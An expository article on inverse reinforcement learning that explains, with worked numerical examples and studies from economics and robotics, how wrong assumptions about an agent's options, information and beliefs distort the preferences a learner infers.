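# How a Wrong Model of an Agent Distorts the Preferences Inferred by Inverse Reinforcement Learning

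## What inverse reinforcement learning infers and what it must assume

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what an agent wants from what it does. The agent can be a person, an animal or a machine. A learner, which is the algorithm or analyst doing the inferring, watches the agent act and searches for a reward function that would make its behaviour sensible. A reward function assigns each situation or action a number for how much the agent values it. Engineers use IRL to train machines on tasks whose goal is hard to write down, such as driving well. Economists and cognitive scientists use closely related methods to explain how people choose. Some researchers, most notably the computer scientist Stuart Russell, have proposed IRL as a way for AI systems to learn human values.

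A reward function cannot predict behavior without a model of how the agent chooses actions based on its preferences. If that model is wrong, the learner can infer the wrong preferences from ordinary behavior. Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of someone who wants a drink and walks from home to a café that has already closed, having mistaken its opening hours. A learner that assumes the person knew the café was closed cannot explain the trip by a wish for a drink, so it will infer some other preference, such as a liking for walks.

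### States, actions and rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning is usually formalized using a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice in which the next situation depends only on the current one and the agent's action. The café trip is small enough to write out in full.

A state describes everything about the world that bears on the choice. Here the starting state is either "at home, café open" or "at home, café closed", and the actions in both are walking over and staying in. The transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$; here, walking always leads to the café door. The reward function $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each action in each state. Suppose the walk is a mild nuisance worth −1, a coffee is worth 3, and staying in or turning back at a locked door is worth 0. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number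 between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so with $\gamma = 0.9$, a coffee one step away is worth 2.7.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward function and an algorithm looks for the policy that collects the most discounted reward. IRL instead starts from a record of states and actions and looks for the reward function that explains them.

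The link between the two is the value of an action, which adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

$V(s')$ is the reward the agent can expect from state $s'$ onwards. For a coffee lover who believes the café is open, walking is worth −1 + 2.7 = 1.7 and staying in is worth 0.

### Softmax choice and the posterior

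A perfect optimiser would always take the action with the highest $Q$. Real agents do not behave so neatly, and a learner that assumed they did would have to rule out a reward function altogether after a single lapse. Most IRL work therefore assumes softmax choice (also called Boltzmann-rational choice), in which an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{Q(s,a')/\sigma\}}$$

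The parameter $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. As it approaches zero, the agent nearly always picks the best action, and as it grows, the agent becomes closer to choosing uniformly at random. With $\sigma = 1$, the coffee lover walks over with probability 0.85.

Now the learner can apply Bayes' rule. It begins with a prior $P(r)$, its degree of belief in each candidate reward function before seeing anything, and it observes a record $D$ of state-action pairs $(s_0,a_0), \dots, (s_n,a_n)$. Its updated belief, the posterior, is

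$$P(r \mid D) \propto P(r) \prod_{i=0}^{n} \pi_r(a_i \mid s_i)$$

where $\pi_r$ is the policy of an agent with reward function $r$. Each observed action multiplies the weight of a reward function by the probability that an agent with those rewards would have done the same. The product is the likelihood.

### The agent model inside the likelihood

The record of behaviour does not contain $\pi_r$. The learner has to compute it, separately for every candidate $r$, and the computation needs an agent model: a full assumption about how a reward function produces a policy. Writing $M$ for that assumption makes the dependence visible:

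$$P(r \mid D, M) \propto P(r) \prod_{i=0}^{n} \pi_{r,M}(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Every reward function that IRL returns is conditional on $M$, the assumed model of the agent. Four parts of $M$ matter most. The action set lists what the agent could have done in each state. The agent's information is what it knew and believed. The planning horizon is how many steps ahead it considers, which many models represent with a discount factor. The pattern of error is how its choices depart from the best ones, and softmax noise is the default.

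A calculation for the café example shows how much the inferred rewards depend on these choices. Two candidate reward functions have equal prior weight. The coffee lover has the rewards set out above. The stroller enjoys the walk (+1) and is indifferent to coffee (0). The learner sees a visitor to the town walk to the café on an evening when it is closed. The figures below follow from the formulas already given.

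| Agent model | P(walk), coffee lover | P(walk), stroller | Posterior for coffee lover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the café is open; could stay in; $\gamma = 0.9$; $\sigma = 1$ | 0.85 | 0.73 | 54% |
| As in the first row, but knows that the café is closed | 0.27 | 0.73 | 27% |
| As in the first row, but looks no further than the present step ($\gamma = 0$) | 0.27 | 0.73 | 27% |
| As in the first row, but could not stay in | 1 | 1 | 50% |
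| As in the first row, but chooses almost at random ($\sigma = 10$) | 0.54 | 0.52 | 51% |

The act is the same in every row. One act is weak evidence, but more observations make the differences between the inferences larger. Suppose ten visitors with the same tastes, all mistaken about the hours, make the same walk. Under the first agent model, the posterior for coffee rises to 81%. Under the second, the learner favours strolling by about 22,000 to 1.

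### What a wrong model converges to

A statistical model is well-specified if the distribution that generated the data is in the family of distributions the model allows, and misspecified otherwise. An agent model is therefore misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches how the agent really chooses. Misspecification is normal, and Shalizi (2026) remarks in *Misspecification in Statistical Models* that there are very few situations in which anyone should think a model is well-specified. He lists how to interpret a wrong model's parameters among the things he would still like to understand better.

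What happens to the fit in such a case is well understood. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the parameters under which the data are most probable. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, gave a unified treatment of what it does when the model is false, and credited Robert Berk and Peter Huber with first taking up the question of where the estimates end up. A lecture handout, Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), has the core of the argument in a few lines. Let $g$ be the true distribution and $f_\theta$ the model's distribution with parameters $\theta$. As data accumulate, the average log-likelihood approaches

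$$E_g[\log f_\theta(X)] = E_g[\log g(X)] - D_{KL}(g \,\|\, f_\theta), \qquad D_{KL}(g \,\|\, f_\theta) = E_g\!\left[\log \frac{g(X)}{f_\theta(X)}\right]$$

The second quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the true distribution and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same. Because $E_g[\log g(X)]$ does not depend on $\theta$, maximising the likelihood minimises the divergence, and the estimate converges to the parameters whose predictions are closest to the true distribution.

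In IRL, $g$ is the agent's real behaviour and $\theta$ holds the reward numbers. Closeness measures only how well the model predicts the agent's actions, averaged over the states in which the learner happened to observe the agent. It does not depend on the true rewards, so fitting will move a reward number away from its true value if that compensates for a mistake in the agent model.

White concluded that the estimator has a well-defined limit but "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest". A consistent estimator converges to the true value as data accumulate. The café example shows both possibilities. Suppose the café is open on half the evenings, and the visitors, who all assume it is open, walk over 85% of the time whether or not it is. The learner wrongly assumes that they know the hours.

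- Suppose it knows that the walk is worth −1 and has to infer the value of coffee. Only the open evenings bear on coffee under its model, the visitors' belief happens to be true on those evenings, and the estimate converges to 3, which is correct.
- Suppose instead it knows that coffee is worth 3 and has to infer the value of the walk. The best compromise between the two kinds of evening is a value of about +0.93. The learner concludes that people who dislike the walk enjoy it.

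Even in the second case, where the inferred preference has the wrong sign, the predictions are not absurd (97% on open evenings and 72% on closed ones, against a true 85% on both).

A Bayesian learner does no better. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on a set of parameter values that may contain more than one point, and gave an example in which it never converges to a stable distribution over that set. With a correct model, the set contains only the true value. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the analysis to models with infinitely many parameters, where the posterior also concentrates near the points that minimise the divergence, among those the prior allows. A very flexible reward function therefore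 does not prevent this problem if the prior excludes the way the agent actually chooses.

### Hidden quantities and good predictions

Steinhardt illustrates this in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* with a regression example. An analyst has plenty of data that follow a quadratic curve, but fits a straight line to them. The error comes from using the wrong kind of model, not from overfitting, in which a model too complex for a small sample fits noise. A quadratic has no single true slope, so the slope of the fitted line depends on which part of the curve the data came from. For $y = x^2$, the best line through values of $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1 has slope 1, while the best line for values spread evenly between 2 and 3 has slope 5.

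Preferences raise a further difficulty because they are latent, meaning that no dataset records them directly. A shopper may well have real preferences, so an estimate of them can be wrong, whereas the slope in a false linear model has no true value to miss. Steinhardt gives the example of a model that infers what people like to drink from what they buy, without data on the weather. People want cold drinks on warm days. The fitted model may attribute this preference to another variable that tracks temperature, become less certain about people's tastes, or push the estimated utilities of the drinks closer together so that noise can account for the switching. Each of these changes helps the model predict purchases but distorts the utilities. He notes that a variable in the model is not the utility function just because it is called that.

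One reader of Steinhardt's post objected that a capable enough learner would not keep fitting a line to data from a parabola. It would try other curves, find that a quadratic fits better, and keep revising its model until the model appeared well-specified. This is right for the parabola, because the curvature is visible in the data. It is much less reassuring for rewards, because the learner can check a revised agent model only against actions, and a model with the wrong reward function can still predict the actions correctly. Steinhardt suggests counting an inferred value as good only if it predicts well across many different situations, including deliberately altered ones. He concedes that the inferred preferences could still differ from the real ones, but only in ways that could not change the agent's actions in any of those situations.

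Misspecification is a separate problem from non-identifiability, in which several reward functions imply the same policy. Non-identifiability can arise even when the agent model is correct. The fourth row of the café table is an example. If the visitor could not stay in, both reward functions predict the walk with certainty, so even a thousand such walks would leave the learner at its prior of 50%. The true reward function is still among the candidates, however, and a different kind of observation might identify it. With a misspecified model, the learner can rule out the true reward function and become confident in a false one.

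### Two literatures with one formula

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced IRL to machine learning as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They meant it to be used for teaching machines skilled behaviour by example and for finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. They also characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and their entire model of the agent was the assumption that it behaves optimally.

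Economists had been working on the same problem for more than a decade, calling it dynamic discrete choice. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, modelled the decisions of Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. As Iskhakov describes the model in a teaching notebook, each bus comes in once a month, and Zurcher chooses between ordinary maintenance and replacing the engine, with the mileage as the state. Rust used the record of replacements to estimate the costs that would make Zurcher's choices optimal.

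Even here the planning horizon was hard to infer from the data. Rust compared a monthly discount factor of 0.9999 with a factor of 0, which would mean that Zurcher ignored the future, and concluded that the data "clearly reject" the latter. Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, points out that the test's p-value was 0.053, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold. He also found errors in the original data processing, but according to the record of his replication data, correcting them barely changed the p-values.

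The two fields arrived at the same mathematics from different directions, as Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In Rust's model the agent makes no mistakes. The reward of each action includes an extra term that the agent sees and the analyst does not, such as something odd about a particular bus. If these terms are independent draws from an extreme value distribution with scale $\sigma$, the probability that a given action comes out best is exactly the softmax formula, and the value of a state becomes

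$$V(s) = \sigma \log \sum_{a} \exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}$$

Brian Ziebart and colleagues derived the same pair of equations in 2010 without any hidden terms. Their method, maximum causal entropy IRL, selects the most random policy that matches the expert's average totals on a list of relevant features, such as distance driven. Choosing the most random policy avoids assuming more structure than the data require. The weights that enforce the match define the reward function. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir, who introduced Bayesian IRL in 2007, also used softmax probabilities, but they computed $V$ as if all later choices would be perfect and treated the randomness as error.

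The same scatter in the data can therefore come from hidden information or from mistakes, and the softmax formula fits both. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know what is good for the agent. If Zurcher replaced an engine early because he had heard a noise that the records omit, he did what he wanted, but not if he replaced it by mistake.

IRL researchers have mostly wanted reward functions for building machines that behave like the expert. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, a route-preference model with 360 million parameters fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, improves route recommendations. Economists want reward functions for predicting what people will do after a tax or a price changes, and whether they will be better off. A false reward function can work well for imitating the expert for a long time, yet fail immediately when used to predict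 the effects of such a change.

Steinhardt and Evans applied the concern about misspecification to IRL as a possible way to learn human values, where the aim is to recover the reward function itself. They named three things a learner can get wrong about an agent: the actions it could take, the information it had, and its long-term plans. They discussed biases such as forgetting and procrastination alongside information, and they expected other sources of error too. They warned more generally that a learning algorithm can easily infer false values if it is only required to predict actions in-sample, meaning actions of the same kind and in the same situations as those it was fitted to.

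## Specifying which actions the agent could take

A choice is evidence of a preference only in comparison with what else the agent could have done. In the softmax formula, this comparison is in the denominator, which Rawat and Rust write as a sum over the actions feasible in the current state. The learner has to specify these actions, called the action set. If the set includes an action the agent could not take, that action will never appear in the record, and the agent will seem to have rejected it. Steinhardt and Evans warn that the learner may then infer that the agent places a high value on not taking the action.

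### Options the agent never had

Consider an agent that travels to work on 100 days, walking on 60 of them and taking the bus on 40. No taxi serves the area, but the learner believes that the agent could have called one every morning. Each trip is a one-step choice with softmax noise $\sigma = 1$. The ratio between the two observed actions is

$$\frac{\pi(\text{walk})}{\pi(\text{bus})} = \exp\{Q(\text{walk}) - Q(\text{bus})\}$$

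The denominator cancels, so a third option does not change this comparison. The learner estimates that walking is worth $\ln(60/40) = 0.41$ units more than the bus, with or without the imaginary taxi.

The learner gets only the taxi's value wrong. Any probability it gives to taxi rides reduces the probability of walking or taking the bus, which are the only things the agent did. Maximum likelihood therefore pushes the taxi's value down without limit, and the fit approaches that of the true model as that value falls. A more cautious learner can work out which values the record rules out. If the agent took a taxi with probability $p$ each day, 100 days without one would have probability $(1-p)^{100}$, which drops below 5% once $p$ reaches about 3%. A taxi probability of 3% leaves 38.8% for the bus, so the learner concludes with 95% confidence that the taxi is worth at least $\ln(0.388/0.03)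 = 2.56$ units less than the bus.

The agent may actually value a taxi one unit above walking. If so, once a taxi firm opens nearby, the agent will take a taxi on 62% of days, whereas the learner predicted fewer than 3%. A longer record from before the firm opened would increase the learner's error. After 1,000 days without a taxi, the learner would infer that the agent values a taxi at least 4.9 units below the bus.

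The comparison between walking and the bus was unaffected because each action had its own value. Most applications build the reward from features that several actions share, such as price and travel time. If the learner attributes the missing taxi rides to a dislike of spending money, it will apply the same dislike to the bus fare. The error spreads further when choices involve several steps, because the value of reaching a state depends on what the agent can do there. If the learner wrongly assumes that an attractive action is available in a state, it will overestimate the value of every action that leads to that state.

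### Options the learner leaves out or miscounts

The opposite error is to leave out an option that the agent had. If the agent takes that option, the data contain an act that is impossible under the model, and the mistake is obvious. But an analyst may remove or relabel such acts before fitting the model. Suppose the agent also owns a bicycle and rides it to work on 50 additional days. An analyst who drops those days still infers the right value for walking relative to the bus, but learns nothing about cycling, which the agent prefers to the bus. An analyst who records the bicycle rides as walks has 110 walks to 40 bus trips, and the estimated advantage of walking over the bus rises from 0.41 to 1.01.

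A missing option is harder to notice when the agent always turns it down. If a colleague offers the agent a lift every morning and the agent refuses, the refusals are evidence about how the agent feels about cars or about the colleague. A learner whose action set omits the lift cannot use that evidence.

The learner also has to decide how finely to divide the actions. Suppose that the 40 bus trips were 20 on route 7 and 20 on route 9, and that the agent does not care which it takes. A learner that lists the routes separately rates each of them $\ln(60/20) = 1.10$ units below walking, while a learner that lists a single bus option rates it 0.41 units below. If route 9 closes, the agent will take route 7 instead and still ride the bus on 40% of days. The learner with separate routes predicts 25%, because softmax choice divides the lost trips between walking and route 7 in proportion to their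 probabilities.

### Which mismatches do the most damage

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot learns from a person but is wrong about which options the person had. In their example, a shopper in front of two packs of peanuts notices only the one in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

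They labeled each mismatch with a letter and a number. The letter is A if the person could choose the best option on either list, judged by the person's true reward function, and B if only the robot's list contained that option. The number shows how the lists overlap. There is no class B1 because the number 1 means that the robot's list is only part of the person's, so it cannot contain an option that the person lacks. The imaginary taxi belongs to B2 if the agent would have liked a taxi best.

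| Class | Best option open to the person? | The robot's list | Mean regret | Tendency of the robot's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Omits some real options | 0.04 | Too confident |
| A2 | Yes | Has all the real options and some imaginary ones | −0.04 | Not confident enough |
| A3 | Yes | Omits some real options and adds imaginary ones | −0.001 | Too confident |
| B2 | No | Has all the real options and some imaginary ones | 0.228 | Not confident enough |
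| B3 | No | Omits some real options and adds imaginary ones | 2.059 | No clear tendency |

The numbers come from simulations in four grid worlds of 20 by 20 squares. A simulated person showed the robot a path from one corner towards a goal in the opposite corner, across ground with varying amounts of lava. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 2, and the robot had to infer the weights on lava and on each step. For each class, Freedman and colleagues drew six random pairs of lists per grid, or 24 pairs in all. The person showed the best path on their own list. The robot then updated its belief twice, once with the person's true list and once with the wrong one, and planned a route from each belief. Regret is the true reward the robot lost by using the wrong list. It can be negative, since a wrong list sometimes leads to a better route by luck.

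The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong list often left the robot's route no worse. The small average regrets for A1 and A2 are indistinguishable from zero, with a standard deviation of 0.49 over 24 runs. Their effects on confidence are clearer. Robots with too short a list ended up more certain, although one would expect them to be less certain, since a choice from a list of one carries no information. The paper does not explain this result.

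A theorem in the paper accounts for the exact symmetry between A1 and A2. Swapping the two lists turns a case of A1 into a case of A2 and reverses the sign of the regret. If each pair of lists is as likely as its swapped version, and the person would make the same choice from either list, the regrets cancel and the expected loss is zero. Real mistakes are unlikely to be so balanced. An analyst who lists everything on the supermarket shelf will include options that shoppers missed far more often than leave out options they noticed.

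B3 was the severe class, with a worst-case loss of 24.7 units of reward, compared with at most 1.2 in A3 and 1.6 in B2. In one example, the person has only two paths to choose from, both bad, and shows the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list omits the path the person rejected and includes several that are shorter and have less lava. The path the person shows is therefore the longest and has the most lava of any the robot considers possible, so the robot infers that the person wants long walks through lava. With a B2 list, which must include the rejected path, the robot correctly infers that the person dislikes lava, but it still infers the wrong sign for path length. Similarly, if a commuter walks for an hour in the rain because the only bus takes two hours, a learner that omits the bus and wrongly includes a taxi and a train would infer that the commuter enjoys long wet walks.

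Freedman and colleagues conclude that a designer should err towards a long list of options, since this makes B3 less likely. They acknowledge that random lists are unrealistic, and they also tested one list based on a plausible human habit. Their simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal, since people take "goal" to mean the end. The robot also considered a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. This small difference reduced the robot's reward by 0.67 units, even though the robot's list was the longer one. A long list therefore offers some protection against the worst inferences, but it doesn't prevent errors caused by including options the person never considered.

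### Options the agent did not notice

The standard economic model of consumer choice assumes that people consider everything on offer. Barseghyan, Coughlin, Molinari and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, distinguish the feasible set, which contains all the alternatives, from the choice set, which contains those the person actually chooses from. They point out that the basic argument for inferring preferences from choices fails if the analyst does not observe the choice set. In many economic models, the choice set is a consideration set, meaning the options on offer that a person notices.

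*Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (2023) mentions several reasons an option can be missing from an agent's choice set, including budgets, a lack of ready cash, choice overload and cognitive limits. The likelihood of the observed choice is the same whether a shopper could not afford a bulk pack with a lower unit price or did not see it. But someone who wants to help the shopper needs to know the reason, because pointing out the pack is useful only if the shopper had not seen it.

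*What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) measured how much assuming full attention can distort estimated preferences. It studied Medicare Part D, the US prescription drug insurance programme for older people, in which members can change plan every year. The sample had 79,286 people in 2008 and 2009, each with about 12 plans to choose from, and 93.7% stayed in the plan they already had.

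A standard softmax model, which assumes that everyone considers every plan, can explain why people rarely switch plans only by making switching very unpleasant. It put the cost of getting used to a new plan at \$1,224. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl then fitted a model in which people may not look at other plans at all, and may overlook some when they do. The estimated cost fell to \$287. In the first model people also seemed to like financial risk, which is strange for buyers of insurance, while in the second they disliked it. The second model implied that people considered an average of just under two plans a year.

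The two sets of preferences lead to opposite predictions about an untried policy that would move people into the cheapest plan and let them opt out. If changing plans costs \$1,224 and everybody is attentive, everybody would immediately switch back. The model with inattention predicts that 96% of those moved would stay. The average benefit would be only \$46 a person, but if the policy moved only people whose savings exceeded the cost of changing, each of them would gain about \$479.

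Nobody recorded which plans these people had noticed, so the field data cannot confirm that \$287 is the right figure. The second model also has the awkward result that its consumers care a good deal about a dollar of premium but hardly at all about a dollar of expected out-of-pocket cost. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl allow for such errors and count the two kinds of dollar equally when they calculate the benefits of the policy.

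They did have the true lists in a laboratory experiment, where 149 Yale students each made 50 choices from random selections drawn from ten goods. The researchers made expensive goods more likely to appear. A model that assumed all ten were always available estimated the effect of a dollar of price at −0.054, compared with −0.173 when the true selections were used. It underestimated the effect because students had bought expensive goods more often simply from seeing them more often. It also repeated the taxi error. It rated one good that rarely appeared 1.41 units worse than the tenth good, the point of comparison, while the estimate using the true selections was 0.37 units better. The model with limited consideration, which did not use the selections either, estimated the price effect at −0.157 or −0.196, depending on the fitting method. This was a favourable test, since the researchers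 had generated the selections with the same kind of formula that their model assumes.

### Recognising actions in raw records

So far the learner has known what the agent did and has been wrong only about the alternatives. With video, the learner must also work out what the agent did. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a video of two pilots flying a plane, where the frames jump forward in time and an action may be as slight as a nod or a nudge of the controls. They expected clicks and scrolling on a computer to be much easier to use, because the software records both what the person saw and what they did. But such data leave out people who rarely use computers and preferences about physical activities.

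Recent methods try to discover actions from video automatically. One model compresses the change between two frames into a short code, and another predicts the later frame from the earlier one and the code. If only the agent moves, the code describes its actions. In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) tested this with four simulated bodies in front of moving backgrounds, with a shaking camera and changing colours. The codes then captured a good deal of the background. Forcing the code to be very simple, as other researchers had done to keep out irrelevant detail, could make this worse, because background movement may be the simplest explanation of what changes on the screen.

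A redesigned method captured the real actions about eight times as accurately, but a controller trained on its codes still did only slightly better than one that imitated the few labelled examples directly. Using the true actions for about 2.5% of the data while learning the codes helped most. It multiplied performance by 4.2 on average, to slightly under half of what imitation achieved with every action labelled.

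In a simulator, the true actions are the commands sent to the joints. For a person on film, somebody has to decide what counts as an action, and Steinhardt and Evans argue that this decision already involves assumptions about values. In their example, someone attacks one of the pilots, who hits back by reflex. If his body could have done nothing else at that moment, the learner should infer nothing from the blow, as with the café visitor who could not stay in. If the learner's software labels the blow as an action and holding back as the alternative, it will treat the blow as evidence that he wanted to hurt the attacker.

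Philosophers and neuroscientists might try to settle the question by looking at the mental processes that came before the blow. An IRL algorithm never observes them, so it cannot learn from the footage which label is right. An off-the-shelf action classifier will reproduce whatever its makers assumed.

### Choosing an action set and checking it

It is safest to record the options along with the choices, as the Yale experiment did. A website can log which products it displayed, and a transport researcher can find out when the taxis ran. These records show what was available, but the person may not have noticed all of it.

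When there is no record of the available actions, the modeller can treat the action set as unknown and give each possible set a probability. Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, estimate choice sets and preferences together from repeated purchases by the same households. Their method requires either a long enough series of purchases or a fairly small number of possible sets. In data on breakfast cereal, they found that ignoring differences between households' choice sets can bias the estimated preferences.

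A third possibility is to assume that the reward function is known and use it to infer the action set. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews this approach, which is called inverse constrained reinforcement learning. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) look for the restriction that rules out as much of the expected behaviour as possible without ruling out anything the agent did. Suppose the learner already knew, from the agent's years in another town, that the agent values a taxi one unit above walking. The learner would expect about 62 taxi rides in 100 days. The record of 60 walks and 40 bus trips is about $10^{42}$ times as probable if no taxi was available, so the learner could easily detect the restriction.

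This works only if the old reward function still applies. Scobee and Sastry had good reason to assume this in one test, where they learned the reward from people crossing an empty space and then used it to detect a new obstacle. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that ordinary IRL instead treats the agent's problem as unconstrained. If neither the reward nor the constraints are fixed, 100 days without a taxi ride are equally consistent with the agent having no taxi available and with the agent hating taxis. An action whose value the learner already knows can serve as an anchor.

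Rules are harder to model than obstacles because an agent can break them. Scobee and Sastry treat a speed limit and a weak engine as the same kind of constraint, and their method will not infer the speed limit if even one recorded trip exceeds it. A modeller who removes speeding from the action set cannot learn how much the driver cares about the law. A modeller who leaves speeding in will count every lawful trip as evidence that the driver dislikes going faster, unless the reward function has a separate term for obeying the law.

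Some mistakes in the learner's list of actions show up in the data. If the agent takes an action that isn't on the list, the list is incomplete, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that a robot fall back on a safe default behaviour when it observes such an action. If the learner infers a very low value for an option that nobody ever chose, that is a reason to check whether anybody could have chosen it.

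Abaluck and Adams-Prassl found a subtler sign in the way people respond to prices. Take a person with a current plan, numbered 0, and let $\mu$ be the probability that they look at the alternatives at all. Write $s_j$ for the probability of choosing plan $j$, $s_j^*$ for the same probability given that they look, and $p_j$ for its price. In standard models with full attention, the price of plan 0 affects the choice of plan $j$ exactly as much as the price of $j$ affects the choice of 0. If a rise in the price of the current plan makes people more likely to look around, the two effects differ:

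$$\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial p_0} - \frac{\partial s_0}{\partial p_j} = \frac{\partial \mu}{\partial p_0}\, s_j^*$$

In the Medicare data, people's decisions to switch plans were almost three times as sensitive to their own plan's premium as to rival plans' premiums. Inferring inattention from such a gap requires assuming that a dollar matters equally whichever plan it is spent on.

The test cannot detect every wrong action set. If the chance of noticing an option does not depend on prices or other features, the responses remain symmetric. The missing taxi is one such case, because no change in the bus fare would have made a taxi available.

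## Specifying what the agent knew and believed

An agent that has noticed all of its options can still be wrong about where they lead. It acts on its beliefs, but the learner sees only its actions. Steinhardt and Evans describe two ways to misjudge an agent's information. If the agent knows less than the learner assumes, the learner may conclude that the agent does not value something it merely failed to get. If the agent knows more, a sensible plan can look irrational because the learner does not know the reason for it.

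### The closed café in numbers

Suppose the learner watches the café-goer on ten days when the café has already closed, and the agent sets out on eight of them. The agent thinks the café is open with probability 0.9 and counts the walk as a cost of 1. Staying in is worth 0, the softmax noise is $\sigma = 1$, and discounting plays no part. If a coffee is worth $c$, setting out is worth $-1 + 0.9c$. Softmax choice produces a rate of 80% when setting out is worth $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ more than staying in, so

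$$-1 + 0.9c = 1.39 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = 2.65$$

A second learner assumes that the agent knows the café is closed and infers that the walk itself is worth +1.39. Both models give a rate of exactly 80%, so a thousand more days like these would not help distinguish them.

The models' predictions differ once somebody tells the agent that the café is closed. The agent then expects only the unpleasant walk and goes 27% of the time. The false model still predicts 80%, because it assumes that the agent already knew.

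A learner can just as easily make the opposite mistake. Suppose the agent looks up the hours before leaving, so on closed days it goes only 27% of the time. A learner that does not account for this check and still assumes a belief of 0.9 solves $-1 + 0.9c = -1$ and infers that coffee is worth nothing to an agent that values it at 2.65.

The difficulty is that belief and preference enter the calculation as a product. Write $b(s)$ for the probability that the agent gives to being in state $s$. What it expects from an action is then

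$$r(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\, r(s,a)$$

In the first example, a learner given the penalty for the walk can infer only that the agent's probability of an open café times the value of coffee is 2.39. A belief of 0.9 and a value of 2.65 fit this, and so do a belief of 0.5 and a value of 4.77. The belief the learner assumes therefore determines the value it infers for coffee.

Most beliefs are harder to describe than a single probability. Steinhardt and Evans mention a person who takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective. Perhaps the person believes that it works, picked up the wrong pill, or wants the side effects, and each explanation implies something different about their preferences. They also describe a person who keeps forgetting passwords and resetting them. An agent with incomplete information is usually modeled as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which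 it observes clues about the state and updates its beliefs. This model does not easily capture someone who forgets some strings of characters and remembers others, so IRL might infer that the person likes resetting passwords.

### How economists fill in the missing beliefs

Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. This lets the learner estimate the true probabilities from records of what happened and use them as the agent's beliefs. Without the assumption, the learner has far too much to infer. For a problem with ten states and two actions, Rawat and Rust count ten free numbers in the policy but 200 entries in the table of beliefs about what follows each action.

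Assuming rational expectations can still distort the inferred preference. Suppose the café opens on only half of all days, but the agent still believes the probability is 0.9 and sets out 80% of the time. A learner that assumes rational expectations solves $-1 + 0.5c = 1.39$ and values coffee at 4.77, nearly twice the true value. If the agent learned the real odds, it would go on 58% of days, but the learner would still predict 80%. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have proved that even a slightly wrong transition function can lead to a large error in the inferred reward.

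The assumption is also easy to make without noticing. Some recent IRL methods are "model-free", meaning they use the recorded transitions directly and never write down the transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serialised fiction. Each reader must have some expectation about the next episode, but nobody knows how to specify it, so the study uses the episodes that actually followed. This substitute is reasonable only if readers' expectations were about right.

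Rational expectations are most plausible for people who repeat a decision often and notice when it goes badly. Harold Zurcher, the bus superintendent, had years of engine failures to learn from. First-time house buyers and people reacting to a policy that has just changed have no comparable experience.

Economists represent private information with the hidden reward terms in Rust's model. These terms suit a temporary reason for acting, such as an odd noise from one engine. But the standard version draws them independently each period, and they do not change the agent's forecast of the next state. An agent who has heard that the café is shut for the month has the same private information every day, so a model with independent draws will tend to fit the missing trips by lowering its estimate of how much the agent values coffee. Rawat and Rust call the independence assumption restrictive and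 say it is made for computational convenience. Methods that relax it are still burdensome.

The economist Charles Manski argued in *Measuring Expectations* (2004) that researchers should ask people what they expect and record it as probabilities, for instance by asking for the percent chance of an event. Observed choices may be consistent with many combinations of preferences and expectations, and economists had commonly dealt with this by assuming particular expectations. People's answers can replace such an assumption or test it. In the café example, one honest answer of "90%" would fix the value of coffee at 2.65.

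The method depends on people acting on the probabilities they report. If the café-goer answered "60%" but acted on 90%, the learner would infer a value of 3.98 for coffee. The method also can't be used with animals, or with people who appear only in old records, because they can't be asked.

### Recovering beliefs when the reward is known

If a wrong belief can look like a strange preference, then knowing an agent's preferences should let us infer its beliefs. Professional tennis is a good test because we can fairly safely assume that the players want to win. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) studied where professionals aim their serves: to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. They gave the server a reward of 1 for winning the service game and 0 for losing it. The unknowns were the server's beliefs about how likely a serve in each direction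 was to land in, and how likely the server was to win the rally if it did.

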